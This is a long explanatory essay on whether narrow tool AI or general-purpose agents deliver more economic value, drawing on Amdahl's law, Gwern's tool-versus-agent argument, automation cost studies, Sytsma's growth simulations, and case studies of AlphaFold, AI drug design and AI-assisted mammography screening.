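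*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with John Gustafson's 1988 point that people with faster computers often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. An insurer that used to inspect one house in fifty before the storm season might inspect all of them. According to the paper, taking on bigger problems probably doesn't remove the constraint entirely, because someone still has to deal with whatever is new in each task.

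There is experimental evidence that reorganizing work around AI raises revenue. Harvard's D^3, a research institute, describes a trial in which 515 startups around the world received access to frontier models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of companies that had reorganized their work around AI. That group found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, which is a large effect for adding only case studies. But these firms were reorganizing around general-purpose models, which they could try on a new job as soon as someone thought of it. A firm that owns a damage estimator has far fewer ways to reorganize its work around it.

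### Systems that act

Often the work that remains for people is deciding what to do. Tool AI is designed to leave this decision to them. Holden Karnofsky, a researcher and grantmaker, argued that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. He thought that since programmers can separate calculating a route from driving it, they could build AI that does only the calculation.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues on economic and technical grounds that this arrangement won't last.

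The economic argument begins with Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading firm's decisions, a faster algorithm can at most double the firm's speed, and a rival that has automated the whole decision will trade first. The incentive to remove the person grows as the machine improves. If the person takes one second, removing them makes the firm twice as fast when the machine also takes one second, and eleven times as fast when the machine takes a tenth of a second.

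People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess," a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly picked from moves the computer suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, including clicking on the wrong square. The humans now mostly prepare openings.

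He adds that advice is usually a substitute for what people want. Drivers, for example, want directions only as a means of arriving. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It accompanying a book on AI risk, makes the same point about today's AI companies, which are building agents because their users want them.

Gwern's technical argument is that agents will also be better at the calculation itself, because learning well involves making choices. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a vaccine spoils, to within a tenth of a degree. A program that learns from samples tested at random temperatures needs on the order of a thousand of them. A program that chooses each temperature can start at 50 degrees, then try 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, so it needs only ten tests. On problems like this, getting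 the error down to ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε for the first program and to log(1/ε) for the second.

Machine learning programs can make similar choices about which parts of an image to examine closely, how long to compute before answering, which examples to train on, and how to design the next network. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had reached.

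Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act and just give advice, so it can do everything a tool can. He notes that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when to hold back. That is a big assumption in medicine, for example, where the agent could learn this only by sometimes acting when it shouldn't.

The technical argument seems right about how developers will build AI, but it shows less about what they will sell. Choosing which X-rays to learn from doesn't involve acting on patients. A company can let software choose its own training examples, and even its own design, and then sell a frozen system that only labels X-rays.

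A more serious problem with using the essay to defend generality is that most of its examples are narrow. A trading algorithm only trades, AlphaGo only played Go, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Waymo's car high on autonomy and low on generality. Gwern mainly argues that systems that act will beat systems that advise, and an economy of narrow agents would be consistent with that. Generality matters when an agent's task is long and open-ended. An agent arranging a business trip may run into a canceled flight, a visa rule and a hotel that answers only in Portuguese, and nobody can list all such surprises in advance.

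### What buyers will pay for a person to check

Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. He mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated system made enormous losses before people could work out what was wrong and stop it. The strongest reply to him is that buyers want reliability and control as well as speed.

The value of a human check depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision 2% of the time, and a reviewer who costs $2 per decision catches 80% of the errors. If the agent issues refunds and a wrong one costs $50, the reviewer prevents 0.02 × 0.8 × $50 = 80 cents of losses per decision, so the company should do without the reviewer. If the agent approves prescriptions and a mistake costs $1,000, the reviewer prevents $16 of losses per decision and is worth hiring. But if a better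 agent makes these mistakes only 0.1% of the time, the reviewer again prevents only 80 cents of losses per decision. The reply to Gwern is strongest where mistakes are very expensive, and it weakens as AI improves.

But improving AI that far can cost a lot. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, fine-tuned an image-recognition model in 80 configurations to estimate what accuracy costs. For a simple yes-or-no task, like spotting a defect, they calculate that a small setup could replace 80% of the human work. With four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the parameters, it could replace 91%. Because the last few percent cost so much, a company will often find it cheapest to automate only part of the work and keep some people for the difficult cases.

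The need for human review limits the value of general systems too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification limits growth more than the cost of automation does. If a frontier agent can settle in a second an insurance claim that used to take an employee ten hours, but the company requires an employee to spend an hour reviewing the result, output per employee rises only tenfold. A narrow system that the company trusted without review could therefore be worth more than a general one that it had to check.

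### One system for each task

Gwern also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a modern economy contains so many different tasks that creating special-purpose software for all of them would be infeasible.

Whether it is worth building a system for a particular task depends on how often somebody will use it. Let F be the cost of building the system, h the cost of having a person do the task once, and m the cost of having the machine do it once. After N uses, the owner has spent F + mN on the machine and avoided spending hN on people. These are equal when

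N = F / (h − m)

This break-even volume is the build cost divided by the saving per use. Below it, the owner loses money by automating. (For the lease specialist in the earlier example, it is 1,400 leases.)

Consider an online shoe store that inspects returned shoes to decide which it can sell again. These numbers are invented:

| | Narrow system | General-purpose model with instructions |
|---|---|---|
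| Cost to set up | $600,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost per inspection | $1 | $2 |
| Saving against a person at $5 | $4 | $3 |
| Break-even volume | 150,000 shoes | 667 shoes |

People are the cheapest option for a store that will inspect fewer than 667 shoes. The narrow system saves a dollar per shoe compared with the general-purpose model but costs $598,000 more to set up, so it is cheapest only above 598,000 shoes. Between those volumes, the general-purpose model is cheapest. Plenty of tasks in a real economy probably fall into that middle range, and an economy with only narrow systems would leave many of them to people.

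### Which vision tasks are worth automating

The most careful attempt to do this calculation for real jobs is *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an MIT-led study of computer vision, which covers work like checking products for damage and reading medical scans. The team searched an American government database of about 1,000 occupations and 19,000 tasks and identified 420 tasks that a vision system might do. They then asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be and what it would cost to collect examples.

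The study used the answers to estimate the cost of a system that performs as well as the workers. Engineers build each system by fine-tuning an existing vision model for the task. Engineering costs $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for upkeep, plus the cost of data and computing. The study assumed that a system lasts five years and compared its cost with what each firm pays people for the same work.

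One of the study's examples is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A vision system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, but the upkeep alone would cost about 17 times as much. At the study's 5% discount rate, the engineering pays for itself only in a firm that spends roughly $630,000 a year on that task, which at these wages would take about 220 bakers.

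Most firms are far too small to recover the cost of building their own specialized systems. Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of pay for vision tasks goes to work that firms would save money by automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming, so the work worth automating accounts for about 0.4% of that pay. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same team, predicts a first wave of automation and then a slowdown until costs fall a lot or companies find new business models.

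Fine-tuning has become easier since, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with current prices. The study's sensitivity tests suggest what a repeat might find. Lowering any one cost, even cutting engineering costs by 80%, raises the 23% to at most 33%. The share reaches only 49% in a "bare-bones" case, where data and computing are free and a small team builds the system for $165,000, with upkeep of $122,840 a year. Keeping engineers costs too much for most small firms, so cheaper training alone wouldn't raise the share very much. AI that took over the engineers' work could raise it much more.

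The newer study by Li and colleagues, from the same MIT group, doesn't settle the question because it takes its costs for engineers, data and computing from the 2024 study. Unlike that study, it includes cases where firms automate part of a task. It estimates that firms acting alone would automate work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, 8.4 points through partial automation and 2.4 through full automation.

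### Sharing the cost

Both studies also contain the best reply to Bostrom, which is that narrow systems look uneconomic mainly when every firm has to build its own. The bakery can't afford its own system, but all the bakeries in the country could share one. Svanberg and colleagues found that if a single system did each task for the whole American economy, automation would be worthwhile for 88% of the pay for vision tasks. Li and colleagues get 96.7% when firms share systems only within an industry group, and 99.6% when they share them across the economy.

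Li and colleagues find that if one AI system served the whole economy, full automation would be the cheapest option for vision tasks that account for 95.8% of the pay for such tasks. This weakens the case for keeping people involved. Their conclusion that partial automation will last therefore depends on limited sharing of AI systems between firms.

If firms shared one system for each of the roughly 19,000 tasks in the government database, at $1,765,000 per system, the total cost would be about $34 billion, a very small sum next to the American wage bill of trillions of dollars a year. That estimate is surely too low, since many of the tasks are much harder than recognizing an image, and a single entry can include several jobs. Li and colleagues count about 20 separate checks in a truck driver's task of inspecting the vehicle. But even 20 systems per task would cost only about $680 billion.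 Building narrow systems for all these tasks would therefore be feasible if the tasks stayed the same and every firm did them in the same way.

Firms do the same task in different ways, and Svanberg and colleagues doubt that they will soon share AI systems. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumors in ultrasound images, though the task database puts both under one heading. Vendors have to win over customers one at a time, and the necessary data often belongs to firms that don't want to share it. One manufacturer in the study wanted to identify its own industrial parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside developer would have the pictures to train on. Svanberg and colleagues took this as a reason why general-purpose models wouldn't displace specialized ones. The example looks weaker now, because the manufacturer may be able to send a general-purpose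 model its catalog along with the photograph, without training anything.

A similar dispute appears in a forum essay, *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, and the comments under it. The essay argues that training many separate AIs makes little economic sense because the next frontier model soon learns to do whatever specialists had done better, though this claim needs testing. Commenters reply that every job has its own context, such as a company's internal documents and its customers' habits, and that giving a model this context is a way of specializing it. If they are right, the set-up cost in the break-even formula never falls to zero. The essay's author thinks it will be small, because people usually become competent at a new job within six months to three years. That period is expensive with a human employee, but a model could get through the same documents much faster, and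 the company could then copy the result.

Bostrom also argued that some tasks would change before anyone finished building all this software, a problem that sharing doesn't solve. The shoe store's narrow system cost $600,000. If it lasts five years and upkeep is $80,000 a year, it costs $200,000 a year and breaks even at 50,000 shoes a year. If the store changes what it sells so often that the system lasts only six months, the yearly cost rises to $1,280,000 and the break-even volume to 320,000 shoes. Rewriting the general-purpose model's instructions every six months costs $4,000 a year, which the store recovers on about 1,300 shoes.

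## How much growth would be lost if AI stayed a tool

An estimate of how much growth an economy would lose if AI stayed a tool has to cover millions of jobs, as well as research, which changes what those jobs can produce later. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, attempts this by comparing two imaginary advanced economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow, specialized systems that help people but never replace them. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and anyone can get more agents by buying more computers.

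### Output in the two worlds

Tool World's output is

Y = K^α (A × L_H)^(1 − α)

Y is GDP, K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, L_H is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology, which makes each worker more productive. Sytsma sets the exponent α, capital's weight in production, at 0.35, so 1% more capital raises output by 0.35% and 1% more workers raise it by 0.65%.

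Agent World has one more term:

Y = K^α [A × (L_H + ω L_AI)]^(1 − α)

L_AI is the number of AI agents at work, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can replace. Sytsma lets ω vary from 1 to 10, because an agent could work around the clock and might also work faster. If a town with 100 workers adds 20 agents that each do the work of five people, its effective labor doubles to 200. With no new buildings or machines, output is multiplied by 2^0.65, an increase of about 57%.

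The number of agents depends on computing hardware:

L_AI = χ K_C

K_C is the stock of hardware, and χ is how many agents each unit of it can run. Each year the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Sytsma also allows for a takeoff, starting between 2026 and 2030, after which agents help to produce more agents and χ rises as hardware gets cheaper. When the price of hardware has fallen to a quarter of its 2025 level, the same hardware can run from 15% more agents to four times as many, depending on how strong this feedback is.

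Agents therefore raise output, and higher output pays for more agents. Tool World lacks this feedback loop because its labor force grows only as fast as its population, at 0.7% a year in 2025 and 0.5% by 2045.

### Where new ideas come from

Technology improves through research. The yearly addition to A is

λ R A^φ

where R is the amount of research effort, λ is a constant that makes the model match actual productivity growth in 2025, and φ is 0.45. Ideas get harder to find in this model. If A doubles, A^0.45 rises by only 37%, so researchers add to technology faster than before but not twice as fast, and its percentage growth slows. Keeping that growth rate constant would take 46% more research effort. (Sytsma's verbal explanation treats φ itself as the drag on growth, which would make the figure 37%.)

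In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers multiplied by 1 + ψ_tool, where ψ_tool is the boost they get from AI and ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. At the top of that range, 1,000 researchers do the work of 1,900. In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus ψ_agent times the number of agent researchers, where ψ_agent ranges from 1 to 20. A thousand people and a thousand agents would do the work of 2,000 to 21,000 people, and the number of agents can keep growing.

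### A thousand runs

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times. Each run used a random value for every uncertain quantity, drawn by a method that spreads the values evenly across that quantity's range. Each run simulated both worlds from the same starting point in 2025. Sytsma also simulated a baseline economy without AI.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
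|---|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median yearly growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045, it is on average about 3.6 times as large.

The average of 3.6 times overstates the typical result, because Agent World ends up hundreds or thousands of times larger in a few runs. If both economies grew at their median rates for 20 years, Agent World's would end up about 65% larger, which is still a very large gain.

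Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs, agents need a lot of hardware and the economy buys little of it, so there are hardly any agents. Agent World can then end up with less research than Tool World, because its formula gives human researchers no boost from AI tools.

The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, some of which are close to guesses, so 98% is not the probability that agents would win. The range for χ runs from one agent per 100,000 units of hardware to one per 100. Sytsma calls this range extremely speculative, and found that χ affected the growth gap more than any other uncertain quantity.

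### What safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also calculated how valuable Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output. He added up each world's output through 2045, discounting it by 8% a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts as about 21 cents today. He then calculated how much larger Tool World's total would have to be for a planner to value the two worlds equally.

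A planner who hardly minds risk would need Tool World's total to be 23% larger, an increase worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP. A very risk-averse planner would need only 10%, or 1.2 times GDP, because they give little weight to the few runs with very large gains. If society valued avoiding a catastrophe at 60 years of GDP, cutting its probability by two percentage points would be worth 1.2 years of GDP.

These figures are surprisingly small next to an economy 3.6 times as large, because the two worlds stay fairly close for the first 10 to 15 years in most runs and discounting shrinks the later differences. Stopping the count in 2045 also lowers them a lot. If the growth gap continued after that, the break-even value would be between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. Delaying agents costs less than giving them up. At the same discount rate, bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60% of a year's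 GDP in the median case.

### What the comparison assumes

Sytsma says it is unsurprising that Agent World usually outperforms Tool World, since he defined Tool World as an economy limited by its human population. A less obvious restriction is that AI doesn't appear in Tool World's production function, so tools help only researchers. In this model, a damage estimator that lets an insurance employee settle five claims in the time of one would add nothing directly to GDP.

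This leaves out most of what companies buy narrow systems for. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity in various jobs by 14% to 60%, but uses them only to set how much AI boosts research. If tools made every worker 14% more productive, output would rise by about 9%, three times the gain that Tool World gets from AI. That overstates the gain, since tools would do little for some jobs, but assuming no gain at all surely understates it.

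The model's assumptions are much more favorable to Agent World. Its agents are safe and do what people want, companies adopt them without disruption, and energy shortages don't explicitly limit their number. Real economies adjust more slowly, and Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, points out that electricity and the internet took time to have their full effect and that AI may follow the same path. The model also treats agents as perfect substitutes for human workers, so enough of them could replace a kindergarten teacher as easily as a bookkeeper. Sytsma acknowledges that if people and AI instead needed each other to produce output, the human workforce would limit growth in Agent World too.

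The biggest difficulty in applying this comparison to the dispute about narrow AI is that the two worlds differ in autonomy as well as generality. Waymo's self-driving car is narrow, but Tool World excludes it because it replaces a driver. A general-purpose model that only gives advice is still a tool. An economy could ban general systems and still have thousands of narrow ones that each took over a whole job, much as Drexler imagined. That economy would get some of Agent World's gains, perhaps a large part of them.

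Sytsma's gap is therefore mainly an estimate of the growth lost by keeping a person involved in every task. In his model, giving up generality alone can reduce growth by no more than this, and by less if narrow systems could work unsupervised. The difference depends largely on whether such systems could do research.

### When agents do nearly all the research

Sytsma grouped the simulated economies by the share of researchers who were agents. Where agents made up less than a quarter, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World. Where they made up more than 90%, growth by 2045 was faster by more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year, depending on which of Sytsma's figures is used.

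This is partly arithmetic. If the number of human researchers is fixed and agents make up a share s of the total, the research workforce is 1/(1 − s) times as large as it would be without agents. It is 1.1 times as large at a share of 10%, twice as large at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Going from 10% to 50% adds less than one agent per human researcher, while going from 50% to 90% adds eight.

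Ideas also become harder to find, which offsets a modest increase in research effort. Even in the runs where agents did more than 90% of research, productivity growth fell below its initial rate between about 2037 and 2040. It recovered after 2042, once there were enough agents to outweigh the growing difficulty.

An economy where agents make up 90% of researchers probably also has a vast number of agents producing goods and services, because the same hardware runs agents in research and in production. The 90% threshold is partly a sign of this, so a government would gain nothing by firing its human researchers to reach it.

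In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. People still supervised the work, so Campbell (2026) sensibly put "leads" in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

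If 26% were a share of researchers in Sytsma's sense, there would be only 1.35 times as much research as people could do alone, near the bottom of his curve. But leading a project under supervision isn't the same as replacing a researcher, and Anthropic's work is a tiny part of the research an economy depends on, which also includes testing drugs and breeding crops.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that the threshold may not hold within a single field. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, which had access to the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. If so, large gains arrived long before AI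 led 90% of the work. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Faster progress in AI is also not the same as faster GDP growth.

### Economies held back by their hardest tasks

Computers can do the calculations in a research project very quickly, but as Jones points out, people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. AI is getting better at such decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Until AI can make nearly all such decisions, the ones left to people can hold back the rest of the research.

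Economists call tasks like this weak links. Jones and Tonetti extended their formula for the gains from automation, which is related to Amdahl's law, into a model of growth over time in which every task is essential. Businesses automate a task when machines become cheaper at it than people. Automation also speeds up research, which improves the machines. Sytsma's agents benefit from a similar loop, but they can do every job from the start, while Jones and Tonetti's machines take over one task after another.

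The result depends a lot on how fast machines improve. In American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at today's growth rate. In the computer industry, the difference has been 9.5 points a year. If AI makes machines everywhere improve that fast, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Growth in the model then keeps accelerating, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people, though nobody expects infinite income in reality.

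Jones and Tonetti trace the difference to one number, Φ, which measures how strongly output, ideas and automation feed back into one another. If Φ is below 1 and population grows at rate n, income per person eventually grows at

Φn / (1 − Φ)

Continuing the historical pattern gives Φ = 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year, even in the slow scenario, but reaching that rate would take an extremely long time because weak links delay the acceleration. For computers, Φ is about 2, so there is no steady rate and growth explodes.

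If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls toward the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. But in the slow scenario, this economy looks almost the same for the next 75 years as one that will automate everything, so growth figures would be a poor way to tell whether the last tasks can be automated.

The two models differ most when automation is nearly complete. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, infinitely productive machines doing 95% of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6 if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.3, and by 20 if it is 1/2. The lower figure happens to match Sytsma's average gap for 2045, but his agents reach it with finite productivity because they can do every task.

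Weak links therefore weaken the economic case for agents over the next few decades, but not necessarily after that. An economy that relied on narrow systems would lose little while people still had to do many essential tasks even with general systems available. It could lose far more later if only general systems could do the last of those tasks.

People who expect fast progress in AI think the long delay comes from the assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. He was criticizing an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become visible only after 2100. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he expects automation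 to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% in the version given in that post, but just under 10% in the March 2026 version. The estimates are so sensitive that the exact dates deserve little trust, though the reason for expecting a delay seems sound.

Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner. Breaking one link breaks a chain, so a criminal with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could do great harm by hacking the financial system or a virology lab.

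### A decade of small savings

The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects far smaller economic gains from AI than any of these people. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts his estimate that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which GDP grows by up to 18% a year.

Acemoglu estimates the gain from AI by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. He starts with the roughly 20% of work that AI could affect and assumes that companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that, which leaves 4.6% of all work. He takes the 23% figure from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision. With an average cost saving of about 15%, the gain is 0.046 × 0.15, or roughly 0.7%.

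The calculation is reasonable for a technology that makes existing work somewhat cheaper. But it leaves out new ideas, and it uses the vision study's assumption that each firm pays for its own system, which keeps the 23% low. As Jones and Tonetti note, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got a much larger gain of about 0.7 percentage points *a year*. If that lasted until 2045, the economy would be about 15% larger than without AI, compared with 3% in Sytsma's Tool World.

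Sytsma sees some support in Acemoglu's work, because Tool World's extra 0.2 points of yearly growth are close to the 0.10 to 0.16 points he attributes to Acemoglu. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because Acemoglu counts savings on existing work but not faster research, and Sytsma does the reverse. If both are right about the part they measured, tools would add roughly 0.3 points a year.

### Output and wages

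All these estimates concern total output, but workers could gain from a smaller economy if they received a larger share of it. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) studies how AI's mix of strengths affects income from work. In the paper's model, each problem requires two kinds of knowledge, and AI is better than people at one and worse at the other.

The best kind of AI for workers depends on whether people and machines can combine partial solutions. Suppose a builder understands the ground under a house and an AI can do the structural calculations. If they can combine their work, an AI that can also assess the ground makes the builder less necessary. When such combination is possible and people are good enough at their part, their incomes are highest if AI is designed to be as strong as possible where they are weak and to do as little as possible where they are strong.

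But if only complete solutions are useful, the builder can help only with houses whose structure they also understand. An AI that knows both subjects can then raise the builder's income, because it stops asking for help with houses the builder couldn't have handled anyway. In that case, when people are weak enough at one kind of knowledge, their incomes are highest with an AI that is good at everything.

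## What narrow systems have delivered

Sytsma's Tool World gains very little from AI, partly because he assumed that tools help only researchers. Narrow systems already in use better show what such tools can add. The strongest cases come from biology, medicine, advertising, transport and weather forecasting. Revenue is a poor guide to value in most of these fields. For example, AlphaFold, whose creators won a Nobel Prize, is free to use. The systems that bring in the most money are those that choose which advertisements people see.

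### Predicting the shape of a protein

Proteins perform most of the tasks in living cells, such as carrying oxygen and fighting infections. Each protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but finding the shape is much harder. The traditional method is to grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it, which has often taken years for a single protein.

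AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It starts by looking up similar proteins in other species. Suppose that in species where the 20th amino acid is different, the 85th is usually different too. The two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed to match. A neural network combines many such clues with what it has learned from known structures. It then predicts the position of each atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

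In a 2020 competition, the protein structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind and a European research institute have since put more than 200 million predicted structures online, free to download.

The broadest evidence of AlphaFold 2's effect on science comes from *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), which analyzed 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. It found nearly 41,000 papers linked directly to the main AlphaFold 2 publications. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more *experimental* structures to the public database than other structural biologists did, and the proteins they studied were more unusual. Although AlphaFold 2 predicts structures without experiments, a good prediction helps biologists interpret their X-ray data and makes an unfamiliar protein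 less risky to study.

However, their output of papers was only 2.5% higher. A biology project also needs a good research question, months of laboratory work and a written paper, and AlphaFold provides none of these. Amdahl's law would predict roughly this result for an excellent tool that speeds up one step. Counting papers may also miss the main benefit, since papers that built on AlphaFold 2 received about 29% more citations than comparable work.

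The effects on medicine are less clear. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2 as other papers in the field. But when Ampudia Vicente and Richardson followed individual researchers instead of papers, they found no significant increase in clinical citations.

These figures don't prove that AlphaFold caused the difference. Ambitious and well-funded laboratories may have adopted it first, and they would have published good work anyway. The study matched researchers with similar careers to correct for this, but couldn't rule it out. It also treated citing AlphaFold as a sign of using it, which surely overstates how many people rely on it. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, the research group that conducted it, kept full control of the methods.

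Google DeepMind estimates that the AlphaFold database has potentially saved "hundreds of millions" of years of research time. That figure seems to require counting a year or more for each of the 200 million protein structures, although no one would ever have worked out most of them in a laboratory. At $50,000 a year, 200 million years of research would cost $10 trillion. On the same page, DeepMind puts the money saved at "millions of dollars," so its time estimate is a poor measure of economic value.

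AlphaFold is an extreme case of the economics seen in the apple growers' spraying program. Its protein structures are free, so the database earns nothing from the biologists who use it, and they keep the whole benefit. The gain will show up in GDP only if their discoveries lead to something people buy, such as a medicine.

### From structures to medicines

Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded within Alphabet in 2021, is trying to use this kind of prediction to develop medicines. A drug usually works by attaching to a protein, so its designers need to know the protein's shape. They also need to know how tightly a molecule will bind, whether it will be toxic, and whether it will reach the right part of the body. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that the company's drug design engine estimates how tightly compounds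 bind, which helps chemists decide which ones are worth an expensive laboratory test.

The technology has improved quickly. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that its engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together. In November it raised $5 billion, bringing its total funding to $7.7 billion.

It hasn't yet produced a medicine. The funding announcement from Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports positive preclinical results, from before any tests in people, and says the first programs are still moving toward clinical trials. According to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026), the company had hoped to start trials by the end of 2025 but moved the goal to the end of 2026.

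The $7.7 billion therefore reflects what investors expect. Isomorphic Labs gets its revenue from partnerships with drug companies, such as the one it announced with MSD (known as Merck in the United States) two days after the funding round. MSD pays some money upfront, more if the work reaches certain milestones, and royalties on any sales. It also supplies data and is responsible for developing and selling the drug, so much of the value of a successful medicine would go to MSD and its patients.

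The value of a better design engine depends on why drugs are slow and expensive to develop. Suppose a new medicine takes twelve years, four of them spent finding the molecule. An engine that found it instantly would still leave eight years of trials and approvals. But about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. If better molecules cut that to eight in ten, the same spending on trials would produce twice as many medicines. That would be far more valuable than saving four years, but nobody will know whether Isomorphic can do it until its drugs have been through trials.

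The company is also becoming a less pure example of narrow AI. It combines its engine with agents that "navigate and reason over" complex biological systems. If those agents run on general-purpose language models, as most agents do, a general system helps choose which molecules the narrow one predicts.

### Reading mammograms

In breast cancer screening, narrow AI has helped patients in a large randomized trial in Sweden. European screening programs normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, software scored each woman's mammograms for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software as a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images.

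Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the full results for about 106,000 women, half of whom got the ordinary two readings. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. False alarms were no more common. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the numbers behind these percentages:

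| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

The second row matters most, because cancers that appear between screenings tend to be more dangerous. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The study was designed only to check that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure. AI-supported screening met that standard, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. News reports that AI "reduces" these cancers by 12% therefore overstate the result.

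Women were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer, yet radiologists found 65 more cases in the AI group. Without AI, some of these would probably have been found at a later screening. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Reassuringly, detection improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts, which are more likely to be harmless.

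Interim results from the same trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The financial saving is modest. With two readings for each of 53,000 women, or 106,000 in total, AI would save about 47,000 readings. If a reading takes a minute, that is around 780 hours, or less than half a year's work for one radiologist. The saving still helps because screening programs are short of radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

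Most of the value probably goes to women who get treated for cancer sooner, and it won't appear in the software company's revenue. The researchers have not yet worked out whether the system is cost-effective. The trial covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced.

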